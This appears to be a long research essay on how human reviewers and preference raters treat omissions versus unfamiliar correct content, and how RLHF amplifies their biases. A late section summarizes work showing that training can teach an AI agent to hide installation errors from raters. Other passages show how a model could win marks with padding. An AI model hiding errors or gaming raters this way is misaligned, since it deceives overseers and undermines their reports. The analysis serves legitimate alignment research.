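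Not every group is swayed by added neuroscience. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found that undergraduates rated good explanations without neuroscience highest. But the experiment was a classroom exercise meant to make students aware of the problem, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary reader would respond.

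People also tend to prefer explanations that are longer, involve more causes, or add an empty label for the thing being explained. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* credits the finding about causes to Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado. If annotators also prefer more causes, an AI could score higher by adding an unusual cause to its answer, even if the annotator has never heard of it.

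This is evidence against the idea that overseers penalize unfamiliar content, but not quite evidence that they reward correct content. Readers gave credit for irrelevant neuroscience, so they were rewarding the sound of expertise. A remark about ACE inhibitors might benefit from sounding medical, while an equally correct remark in plain words, such as that a cough can come from stomach acid, might not.

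### Weak points can dilute strong ones

A strange point can lower a score even if nobody thinks it is wrong. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes how people who have very strong evidence for something become less convinced when they also receive weak or neutral evidence. Researchers have found this effect in legal, social and other judgments. Logically, such evidence should strengthen a belief slightly or leave it unchanged. The pattern suggests that people average the evidence when they should add it up.

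Suppose a reader rates the strength of three reasons in an answer at 9 out of 10 each, and an unfamiliar fourth reason at 5. A reader who adds would raise the total from 27 to 32. A reader who averages would lower the score from 9 to 8, even though they see some merit in the fourth reason. Because people tend not to notice missing information (omission neglect), the averaging reader would probably score the answer higher if it left the fourth reason out.

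An unfamiliar point dilutes an answer only if it seems weak, and a dull, familiar point would dilute it just as well. Dilution also seems to contradict the finding that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings, but the difference may come from the tasks. In dilution experiments, people often estimate something from several cues, as in *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, where students judged diamond prices and the fuel economy of cars. In the neuroscience experiments, people judged how good an explanation was, and a mention of the brain can seem to supply the missing cause. Annotators who score an answer may be making both kinds of judgment.

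### False alarms and misses

Overseers usually judge the same AI many times, so one odd remark may affect how much they trust the next. Researchers who study how people work with machines have long examined a similar problem with alarms. A false alarm, which sounds when there is no hazard, corresponds to a point that turns out to be baseless, and a miss, where a hazard triggers no warning, corresponds to an omission.

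Designers of safety systems usually set the alarm threshold very low to miss as little as possible, so most alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how operators then trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon.

False alarms don't necessarily damage trust more than misses do. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting on an alarm, from reliance, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as accepting the absence of an alarm as a true sign that nothing is wrong. False alarms give people a reason to stop complying, while misses give them a reason to stop relying, so it may not be possible to rank one as worse overall.

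Driving studies show mixed results even for compliance. The second experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* included both false alarms and misses, and participants ignored the warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less with systems prone to false alarms, while others found similar compliance regardless of the false alarm rate. One found that drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

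The comparison with AI is also limited because overseers often don't learn what the AI missed, whereas a driver who gets no warning about a pedestrian will usually see the pedestrian anyway. Overseers may also count a correct but strange point as a false alarm. They could therefore overcount the AI's false alarms and overlook most of its misses. If they also expect machines to be flawless, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests people do, they may underestimate how reliable the AI is.

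### When a strange point gains or loses marks

In 2015, Fazio and colleagues proposed two accounts of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the first, people search their knowledge and use familiarity only if that search fails. In the second, familiarity comes first and can override what they know. Schmidt and Heck tested both accounts in three experiments in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026). Their results favored the second account but did not rule out the first.

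Let *K* be the chance that a reader knows the answer, *F* the chance that the reader goes by familiarity, and *G* the chance that a reader with neither guesses "true". The two accounts disagree about false statements. For a true statement, their equations reduce to the same expression:

P(reader accepts a true statement) = 1 − (1 − *K*)(1 − *F*)(1 − *G*).

A reader rejects a true statement only if they don't know it, don't find it familiar and then guess wrong. When a correct point is completely new to the reader, *K* and *F* are both near zero, so the chance of acceptance is about *G*. The earlier table of expected losses used an invented 40% chance that a reader calls an unfamiliar point a defect, which corresponds to a *G* of 0.6.

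Expertise raises *K*, so fewer correct points are strange to an expert, but it doesn't make an expert more generous. In the grant competition, researchers from outside the disease area gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who worked in it, and the evaluators closest to a proposal's subject were the harshest. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts see more flaws. They found no sign that experts penalized novelty more or less than outsiders did, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference. The neuroscience experiments show that non-experts are easier to impress, and for them *G* may depend mainly on whether a point sounds authoritative.

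Uncertainty probably lowers *G*, especially if the overseer thinks there is one right answer or that approving a mistake would have serious consequences. A physician who has to sign a clinical note, for example, has less room to be charitable to an odd suggestion than someone browsing for ideas. None of these studies measured *G* under such conditions, so this is a guess based on research on creativity and consumer products.

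Extra time to judge a statement may do little to reduce the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between people who had five seconds or less to judge each statement and people who had unlimited time. What people did when they first saw a statement mattered more. Repetition raised their truth ratings by 0.10 standard deviations if they had first judged whether the statement was true, compared with 0.42 if they had been doing something unrelated. Annotators who check facts all day may therefore get some protection from claims that recur in their work, but much of what feels familiar to them comes from years of casual reading, when they weren't checking facts.

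Extra time is more useful if the overseer can spend it on checking. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, people who received a sign that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, later rated it slightly lower than new statements, so evidence about truth can outweigh familiarity. The students who judged syllogisms also accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, which they could do because they had the premises in front of them. If an AI says only that "blood pressure drugs can cause a cough", the reader has to guess whether this is true, but if it also names the drug class and points to the side effects listed on the package leaflet, a doubtful reader can check the claim in a minute.

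## What human reviewers and annotators catch and mark down

The closest thing to a direct test of overseers is to plant mistakes in AI drafts and see whether reviewers fix them. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained serious mistakes, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelled a medication, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one blamed a stomach bug for a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

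### Four faulty drafts

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each of the four mistakes in AI-generated replies. The average physician missed two-thirds of the mistakes, and only one physician fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty reply without changing a word, so at least a fifth must have edited each one and still missed its mistake.

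Fox and colleagues, who compare the study with their own work on LLM judges, report that the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They tentatively conclude that people do miss omissions, but no more than other errors. If so, this counts against the idea that human overseers overlook missing content more than wrong content.

But four replies are too few to settle the question. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis mistake, and the reported average implies about 27 catches in total, so the other three mistakes must have had about seven each. If the two missed emergencies count as omissions, physicians caught about 12 out of 40 omissions (30%) and 14 out of 40 inaccuracies (35%). Even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would run from omissions being caught about 15 points more often to inaccuracies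 being caught 25 points more often. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only two examples of each type. Recruiting 2,000 physicians would give precise catch rates for these four mistakes but little evidence about omissions in general.

The mistakes also differed in importance. If physicians catch a missed emergency no more often than a misspelled drug name, they may be worse at noticing omissions than inaccuracies of equal importance. But people who read for meaning often skip typos. The ketoacidosis reply also wasn't a pure omission, because it gave a wrong explanation that a physician could object to. The physicians could also see the patient's message, including the symptoms that should have reminded them of the missing advice.

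Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted mistake, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI. Biro and colleagues suggest that mostly reliable drafts made the physicians less vigilant. Less vigilant physicians would miss omissions and false statements, but they would also leave in correct remarks that look strange, because they wouldn't object to anything in a draft they only glanced at before sending.

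### Reviewing with the source at hand

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran a longer exercise with fewer people. They built a system that highlights likely omissions and hallucinations in AI summaries of medical text. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 summaries alongside the source. They marked important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary. The highlights appeared in about half of the reviews, chosen at random. GPT-5 had labelled the true omissions beforehand, using a human-written summary as a guide.

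| | Without highlights (38 reviews) | With highlights (37 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians marked themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions marked by the clinicians or the system | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Hallucinated sentences the clinicians removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |

Without help, the clinicians found about half of the omissions and changed about half of the hallucinated sentences. These similar rates don't show that they caught both kinds of error equally well, because the researchers asked them to look for omissions but counted a hallucination as fixed if a clinician changed the sentence for any reason. One of the three clinicians reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change many hallucinated sentences whether or not the clinician noticed the errors.

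The clinicians also differed widely. Without highlights, one found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third 20%. They marked about 33 sentences per review, and GPT-5 labeled only about 15% of those as omissions. They found half of the omissions on average, partly because they marked a lot of text.

The highlights may not have helped much beyond the omissions they pointed out. The rise in omissions that clinicians marked themselves was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the clinicians changed 51% of the hallucinated sentences the system had flagged, compared with 58% of those it had missed. In an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both conditions. So when the system pointed out more omissions, the clinicians didn't seem to restore more of the missing content. They may have disagreed with GPT-5 about what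 mattered or been short of time.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) goes further, arguing that reviewers of AI-drafted legal documents can't find omissions by reading the output, even in principle, because nothing in it points to what is absent. They would have to redo the work. The clinicians' results partly support this, since they missed half of the omissions despite having the whole source and spending over 11 minutes per review. But the claim is too strong for experts who remember what should be there. The paper's own example is a New York judge who complained that AI-generated filings ignored controlling decisions, so the judge had evidently noticed what was missing.

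*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 radiologists caught different types of error in 100 Chinese emergency reports containing 64 planted errors. Residents caught just over half of all the errors, but only 25% to 50% of the critical omissions. They also caught only 33% of a mixed group of errors such as wrong dates, units and punctuation, so the low rate for omissions may not reflect a specific weakness. The 64 errors were spread over five types, so the percentage for each type rests on only a few examples.

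In an earlier German experiment by Roman Gertz and colleagues, six radiologists looked for 150 errors planted in 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents found 80% on average, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). GPT-4 found 82.7%. Hall (2024), in *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?*, adds that GPT-4 did better than the attending radiologists and residents on omissions, but residents were better at spotting confusions of left and right (89% compared with 78%). The less senior readers may therefore have been relatively weak at catching omissions.

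Neither experiment tests whether readers can think of a missing consideration unprompted. In the Chinese experiment, a typical omission was a problem described in the findings but left out of the conclusion, so a reader could catch it by comparing two paragraphs.

### More omissions, milder grades

Physicians who review notes of their own consultations are best placed to notice gaps because they were in the room. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had 31 physicians use an AI scribe for two months and assess some of its drafts, usually on the day of the visit. In a short survey, the physicians answered separate questions about omissions, hallucinations, bias and "accidental inclusions", which are things someone said in the visit that the AI misattributed or shouldn't have included. They rated each error's risk to the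 patient from 0 to 5, and each point lowered the note's quality score by 0.2.

The physicians assessed 356 notes. The averages and totals below follow from the severity ratings that Taylor and colleagues report.

| | Notes affected | Average severity | Share rated 4 or 5 | Points lost per error | Points lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 2.0 | 11% | 0.40 | 25.8 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 2.7 | 22% | 0.53 | 21.8 |
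| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 2.2 | 15% | 0.45 | 14.8 |

Physicians reported omissions most often, but the average omission lost about a quarter fewer points than the average hallucination. Physicians may have judged leaving something out more leniently, as people do in research on moral judgment, or the missing details may simply have mattered less. The study can't show which, because nobody compared an omission and a hallucination of equal importance. In total, omissions still lost more points than hallucinations, though fewer than hallucinations and accidental inclusions combined.

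One error that physicians rated 1 out of 5 for severity was that the AI had "included irrelevant details", such as the patient's ability to use a computer. That detail could well have been true, so this is a small example of a reviewer marking down correct content because it seemed irrelevant. The content wasn't unfamiliar, though, since the physician had heard it in the visit.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts, and they also complained more about missing information than invented information. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which people classed 54% to 86.3% of errors as omissions.

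These counts show that people do report omissions, but not how many they miss. Suppose a batch of notes contains 100 omissions and 20 fabrications, and reviewers catch 30% of the omissions and 90% of the fabrications. They will report more omissions (30) than fabrications (18), even though they are three times as likely to catch a fabrication.

The counts also depend on what the reviewers were looking for. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, classed only 143 of its 618 findings (23.1%) as omissions. It attributes the difference from earlier audits to how each audit was run, including each reviewer's threshold for what a note should contain. Fox and colleagues describe another study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

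Clinicians disagree about which missing facts are serious. A physician on Fox's team regraded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. Of the seven that the models had graded critical, the physician agreed on three and graded the other four one level lower. This is weak evidence that people are more lenient than models about missing facts, because in later exercises the same physician and an outside clinician differed, with one tending to be lenient and the other strict.

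### What clinicians add and delete

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Of the 1,804 changes they counted, 556 (31%) were insertions, 393 (22%) were deletions and 855 (47%) were replacements. Adding text usually takes more work than deleting it, so the larger number of insertions suggests that clinicians who know a case will often fill in what a draft lacks.

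Much of the detail clinicians added was specific to their specialty. Neurologists described how symptoms had developed over time. Cardiologists explained how much exercise a patient could tolerate, where the draft had mentioned breathlessness only in general terms. Clinicians also added doses and schedules to make medication instructions usable.

Clinicians deleted repeated text, medications irrelevant to their specialty, and symptoms that seemed to come from an earlier visit. They also shortened or removed social details, such as a patient's transport needs. Guo and colleagues point out that such details can be relevant to care because they affect whether a patient can get to appointments or keep up with treatment. They also note that longer notes are harder to use. Clinicians may therefore remove a correct and relevant point because they don't think it is worth the space.

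The clinicians treated patients' own theories similarly. A draft might report that a patient had certain symptoms "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition", and the clinician would delete the clause or replace it with something easier to verify, such as the current dose of her thyroid medication. The deleted clause could be an accurate report of what the patient said, and her theory could be right. Such theories are probably the closest thing to unfamiliar content in any of these studies, though clinicians hear them all the time and may have good reasons to doubt them.

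Some clinicians kept a doubtful claim but softened it, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". An annotator who only chooses between two answers can't do this, and has to either accept the claim as written or count it against the whole answer.

The counts are only a rough guide. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and a one-word insertion counted the same as a new paragraph. Guo and colleagues also had no recordings of the visits, so they couldn't tell whether an edit corrected the AI, suited a clinician's style or introduced a mistake. Some clinicians also edit very little. Of the notes with editing data in the scribe pilot, physicians left about 15% unchanged, and the average share of the AI's words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

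### What annotators penalize

Crowd workers who rate chatbot answers usually can't check them against a patient's record or a specialist's knowledge. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo asked one group of crowd workers to check model outputs for ten kinds of error, and a separate group to give the same outputs an overall score. They then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

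So annotators penalize omissions heavily when the whole answer is missing, as in a refusal, which anyone can notice without background knowledge. The ten kinds of error didn't include leaving out a relevant consideration, so we can't tell from the weights whether annotators penalize that more or less than including an unfamiliar one. The weights are also based on answers from models that made many mistakes current models rarely make, and annotators may weigh errors differently when most answers are good.

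The same researchers had a model write answers in both assertive and cautious tones. Crowd workers caught fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. If a confident tone makes reviewers less likely to flag false claims, it probably does the same for unfamiliar true ones. A model that honestly expresses doubt about an unusual point could then lose more marks than one that states it flatly.

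Experts who compare long answers consider completeness as well as accuracy. In 2023, Fangyuan Xu and colleagues asked specialists in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices, and their reasons included how comprehensive an answer was. Clinicians who rated summaries of simulated patient records had similar priorities. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that in 25 of 70 cases they gave the AI's summary a higher average rating than the one a clinician had written, and in those cases they tended to find that the AI hadn't left out important information. Some of the clinician-written summaries lacked detail and context.

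These raters could check the summaries against the full record, which also helped them catch subtle errors. In one AI summary, a patient's diabetes medication had been increased because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug well, and the blood test that would have measured the disease hadn't been done yet. The invented reason sounds ordinary, so a rater without the record would have had little cause to question it, and might have been more suspicious of an accurate but surprising one.

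### Why raters disagree about omissions

People who rate the same answer often disagree, frequently for reasons other than carelessness. In 2024, Michael Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in preference data by cause and found that most came from vague prompts or different tastes in style. When a prompt is vague, raters can disagree about what the answer should cover, so one may object to an omission that another considers sensible.

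Medical experts also disagree about this. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians independently label omissions. The F1 score for the overlap between their labels, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.85 on summaries of hospital stays but 0.72 on notes of conversations with patients. In an average conversation note, the system failed to highlight 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. Fox and colleagues also mention a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's warnings were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

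In the first section's invented table, an omission loses an expected 0.30 marks, assuming that every overseer who notices the missing point calls it a defect. If only half of them think the point was needed, the expected loss falls to 0.15, and an unfamiliar inclusion would lose more marks than the omission even in the generous case where some readers gave it credit. But disagreement among raters can also help an unfamiliar point, because those who like it may outvote or outweigh those who don't.

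### The preference for longer answers

A preference for longer answers is one of the best reasons to doubt that overseers discourage unusual content, because every extra consideration makes an answer longer. In a study of 195 health questions from a public online forum, health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated the chatbot's answers good or very good 3.6 times as often. But *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that the chatbot's answers were substantially longer. They were also much more likely to seem empathetic. We can't tell from the study how much of the preference came from length, tone or better information.

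Votes from the general public show a similar pattern. In 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers, tried to separate the effects of style and substance on votes. Length influenced votes more than any other style feature they measured, including headings and lists.

If raters like long answers, a model might gain marks by adding an unusual consideration even if some raters object to it. In the invented table, a correct but unfamiliar point lost 0.36 marks when nobody gave it credit. If the extra sentence gained 0.40 marks for its length alone, the model would score 0.04 marks higher by including the point than by stopping early.

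But the model could instead fill the same space with something familiar. A sentence advising the reader to drink plenty of fluids and see a doctor if symptoms persist would earn the full 0.40 marks, and almost no rater would object to it. A preference for length can therefore lead raters to favor an unusual point over saying nothing, but they would favor it over equally long padding only if they gave extra credit for learning something new or recognized the padding.

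Reviewers do sometimes notice padding. The clinicians who edited AI notes regularly cut boilerplate and condensed long passages, and the clinicians who compared patient summaries praised the AI's for being concise. These clinicians had to use the text or were imagining a colleague who would. An annotator who will never act on the answer has less reason to mind the extra reading, and may take length as a sign of effort. Familiar content can also be necessary. If a patient should see a doctor when symptoms persist, an answer that leaves this out is incomplete, even if everyone has heard the advice before.

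None of the studies of answer length separates familiar padding from new considerations. To do so, researchers would need to give raters equally long answers that differ only in whether the added material is useful and whether the rater already knows it.

### The missing experiment

The rest of the evidence has the same gap. The planted-error studies, like most research that compares omissions with commissions, don't test correct but unfamiliar statements. The audits and editing studies include some true but unwanted content, but the reviewers chose what to object to and nobody controlled what they knew. A direct test would have to vary both omissions and unfamiliar correct content in the same study.

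A study could start with a good answer to a question and a relevant, correct point that few raters know. For the persistent cough, that point might be that ACE inhibitors can cause one. Researchers would write several versions of the answer and show each rater only one.

| Version | Unfamiliar point | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Present | Complete |
| B | Absent | Complete |
| C | Absent | Complete, with familiar padding as long as the missing point |
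| D | Replaced by an equally strange false claim | Complete |
| E | Absent | Lacks a well-known consideration of similar importance |

The difference between A and B shows whether raters reward or penalize the unfamiliar point. The difference between B and E shows how much they penalize leaving out something they know. If A scores further below B than E does, raters penalize the unfamiliar inclusion more than the omission. D shows whether raters can tell an unfamiliar truth from an unfamiliar falsehood, because a rater who penalizes both equally is responding only to unfamiliarity.

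Familiarity is hard to study because unfamiliar points may also be less important or rarer in practice, and raters would then be right to value them less. Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching the point to a random half of the raters a week before the rating task, as part of an unrelated quiz. Both halves would then judge the same text, so any difference in their scores would come from what they had learned. A short test at the end could check who remembered the point.

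The raters should give a score before anyone asks them about missing or strange content, since the question might make them look for it. Afterwards they could highlight anything they objected to and list anything they thought was missing. This would show whether raters who penalize omissions lightly don't notice them or notice them and don't mind. Another group could choose between pairs of versions, because raters can see that one version lacks something when the two are side by side.

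If ratings have a standard deviation of one mark, such an experiment would need about 1,570 ratings of each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 marks between them. The ratings should also cover dozens of questions, or the result will depend on a few particular facts, as it did with the four faulty replies. Both crowd workers and specialists would need to take part, and the researchers would have to choose points that are new to each group, because a fact that is new to a crowd worker may be routine to a physician.

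The comparison with version C would show how a preference for length affects a model in training. If A scores higher than B but lower than C, raters prefer an answer with the unusual point to a shorter one without it, but a model can still score higher by writing padding.

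## How preference ratings turn into a training signal

Raters influence an AI system only through the scores that developers compute from their choices and use for training. This process could turn a slight dislike of unfamiliar points into a large change in what the system writes, while missing content that few raters notice could have almost no effect. The mathematics of RLHF helps to show when to expect each outcome.

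### From choices to scores

The reward model rests on the formula in the first section, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It converts the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that raters prefer the first, using the logistic function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Turning the formula around gives the gap in scores:

*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)),

where *P* is the share of comparisons that *y*₁ wins and ln is the natural logarithm. An answer that wins 55% of the time scores 0.20 higher than its rival, and one that wins 75% of the time scores 1.10 higher. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

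The formula assumes that all the choices reflect one set of scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows that when raters' judgments shift during annotation, the reward model fits the average over all the states the raters were in. Averaging over different raters has a similar effect. If a third of raters love an unusual point, a third hate it and the rest don't care, the point gets the same score as one that nobody cares about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each example in a set of open-ended questions, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when annotators' tastes differed.

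### From scores to a trained model

A model that only chased high scores could drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The usual RLHF objective is to find the model π that maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model answers prompt *x* with *y*, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model, which stays fixed. E is the average over the prompts and the trained model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. β sets how heavily the divergence counts against the score.

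This problem has an exact solution:

π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, aims at the same solution.

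Because the formula divides scores by β, a small β turns slight preferences into large ones. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write an answer with or without an unusual point, and raters choose the version without it 55% of the time. The score gap is only 0.20, but if β is 0.1, the model at the optimum leaves the point out 88% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which β is 0.001 and two answers start out equally likely. The one that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

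Real training usually stops well short of this optimum. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that the developers of Zephyr, a small open model, used a β of 0.1 but made only one pass through about 60,000 preference pairs. Still, the formula suggests that how consistently raters prefer one version matters as much as how strongly they prefer it, so a mild penalty can have a large effect if most raters apply it.

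### A reward for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do have such a consistent preference, for conventional text. They base this partly on the research on fluency and familiarity. As a measure of how typical a text is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. A base model has only learned to predict ordinary text, so it gives conventional wording a high probability. They then split the reward into parts:

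*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α ln π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*).

The first term is how useful the answer really is. The second is the typicality bias, with strength α. The last is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. If α is positive, raters score the more typical of two equally useful answers higher.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of having the higher rating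 rose by 42% or 47%, depending on the base model, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 59%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered the estimates slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

Putting the biased reward into the RLHF solution shows what such a preference would do:

π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp((*r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α ln π_ref(*y* | *x*)) / β)

= π_ref(*y* | *x*) · π_ref(*y* | *x*)^(α/β) · exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*) / β)

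= π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ · exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The middle step uses the fact that exp(*c* ln *p*) equals *p* raised to the power *c*. With no bias, γ is 1. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which raises the share of common answers and lowers the share of rare ones. The derivation assumes the base model and the reference model are the same, although in practice the reference model has usually had some fine-tuning.

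Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the base model gives one 80% of the time and the other 20%.

| γ | Strength of the bias | Common answer after training | Rarer answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α = 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.5 | α is half of β | 89% | 11% |
| 2 | α equals β | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | α is twice β | 98.5% | 1.5% |

A rarer answer loses a larger share of its probability. At γ = 2, an answer that the base model gives 5% of the time falls to about 0.3%. This also makes it harder for raters to notice that something is missing. If developers collect new comparisons from the trained model, an answer that omits the point will be paired with one that includes it about 0.3% of the time, down from 5%.

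The rarer answer can make up the difference by being better. For the 80% and 20% answers to end up equally likely, the true reward of the rarer one must be higher by

β · γ · ln(0.8 / 0.2) = (α + β) ln 4 ≈ 1.39 (α + β).

If α and β are both 0.1, the required gap is 0.28. At that gap, unbiased raters would prefer the rarer answer 57% of the time. Even without typicality bias, the threshold would be 53.5%, because the penalty for diverging from the reference model favors common answers. Both thresholds are low enough that a clearly better answer will win easily, so the bias mostly affects choices between answers of similar quality.

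But this assumes that raters can tell how good each answer is. If a rater doesn't know that ACE inhibitors can cause a cough, the remark that mentions them gets little or none of the credit it deserves in *r*_true, so it can't overcome even a small bias.

### Why the estimate doesn't fit the formula

Zhang and colleagues fitted α = 0.57 using the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. We therefore can't combine their α with β = 0.1 to conclude that γ is 6.7, which would push the common answer from 80% to over 99.9%.

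The difference is large for long answers. If the two answers are each 200 tokens long, their log-probabilities differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, which is 0.007 per token. Multiplying that by 0.57 gives a score gap of 0.004, so raters would choose the more common answer 50.1% of the time. With β at 0.1, training would raise that answer's share from 80% to 80.6%.

The effect in HelpSteer comes from much bigger differences. The odds ratios imply that one standard deviation was about 0.6 per token, or around 120 over 200 tokens. A single 25-token sentence could lower the average that much only if it were nearly 5 per token less predictable than the text it replaced. Stories by two base models in another study averaged about 2 per token in total. The HelpSteer result is therefore mainly evidence that raters prefer a conventional style throughout an answer. It is weak evidence about how they would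 judge one unusual but correct sentence in otherwise ordinary prose.

The penalty for such a sentence could well be larger than these averages imply, because raters may focus on the one strange remark and ignore the 175 ordinary tokens around it. To find out, researchers would need to estimate how ratings change with the predictability of an answer's least predictable sentence, as well as with the answer's average predictability.

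### Defects that raters rarely notice

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. If raters see everything and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons determine the true scores up to an additive constant. If part of what happened is hidden, raters guess at it and favor the option with the higher expected score under that guess. Standard RLHF then trains the AI to do what looks best to the raters.

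In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater thinks the agent either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater considers hiding unlikely enough, training favors hiding errors, because the rater prefers a log without errors to one that shows a failure.

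In a second example, the software prints nothing when it installs successfully, but the agent can choose to produce a long log. Raters dislike long logs, but if they suspect that missing output means the agent skipped the installation, training still favors the long log.

Lang and colleagues describe two behaviors that can result when RLHF raters have only partial information. In deceptive inflation, the AI looks better by making raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value to stop raters from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF with partial information doesn't produce the truly best behavior, the AI must do at least one of the two, provided that the same events always produce the same log.

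Raters see a chatbot's whole answer, but they can't see a fact it should have contained. A rater who doesn't know that ACE inhibitors can cause a cough, and reads an answer that never mentions them, is in much the same position as someone reading a log with no sign of an error. Research on omission neglect suggests that people usually judge such omissions charitably, which rewards leaving things out. Suspicious raters would reward putting more in, and an AI trained on their choices might list every conceivable cause of a cough.

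An omission that raters rarely notice can produce a very weak training signal. Suppose the base model includes an important warning in 20% of its answers, and raters compare versions with and without it. Raters who notice the omission always choose the complete version, and the rest choose at random. The reward model learns from the average of these choices, as it does when raters' state varies.

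| Raters who notice the gap | Comparisons the complete version wins | Score gap | Answers with the warning after training, β = 1 | Answers with the warning after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 0.04 | 21% | 27% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 23% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 43% | over 99.9% |
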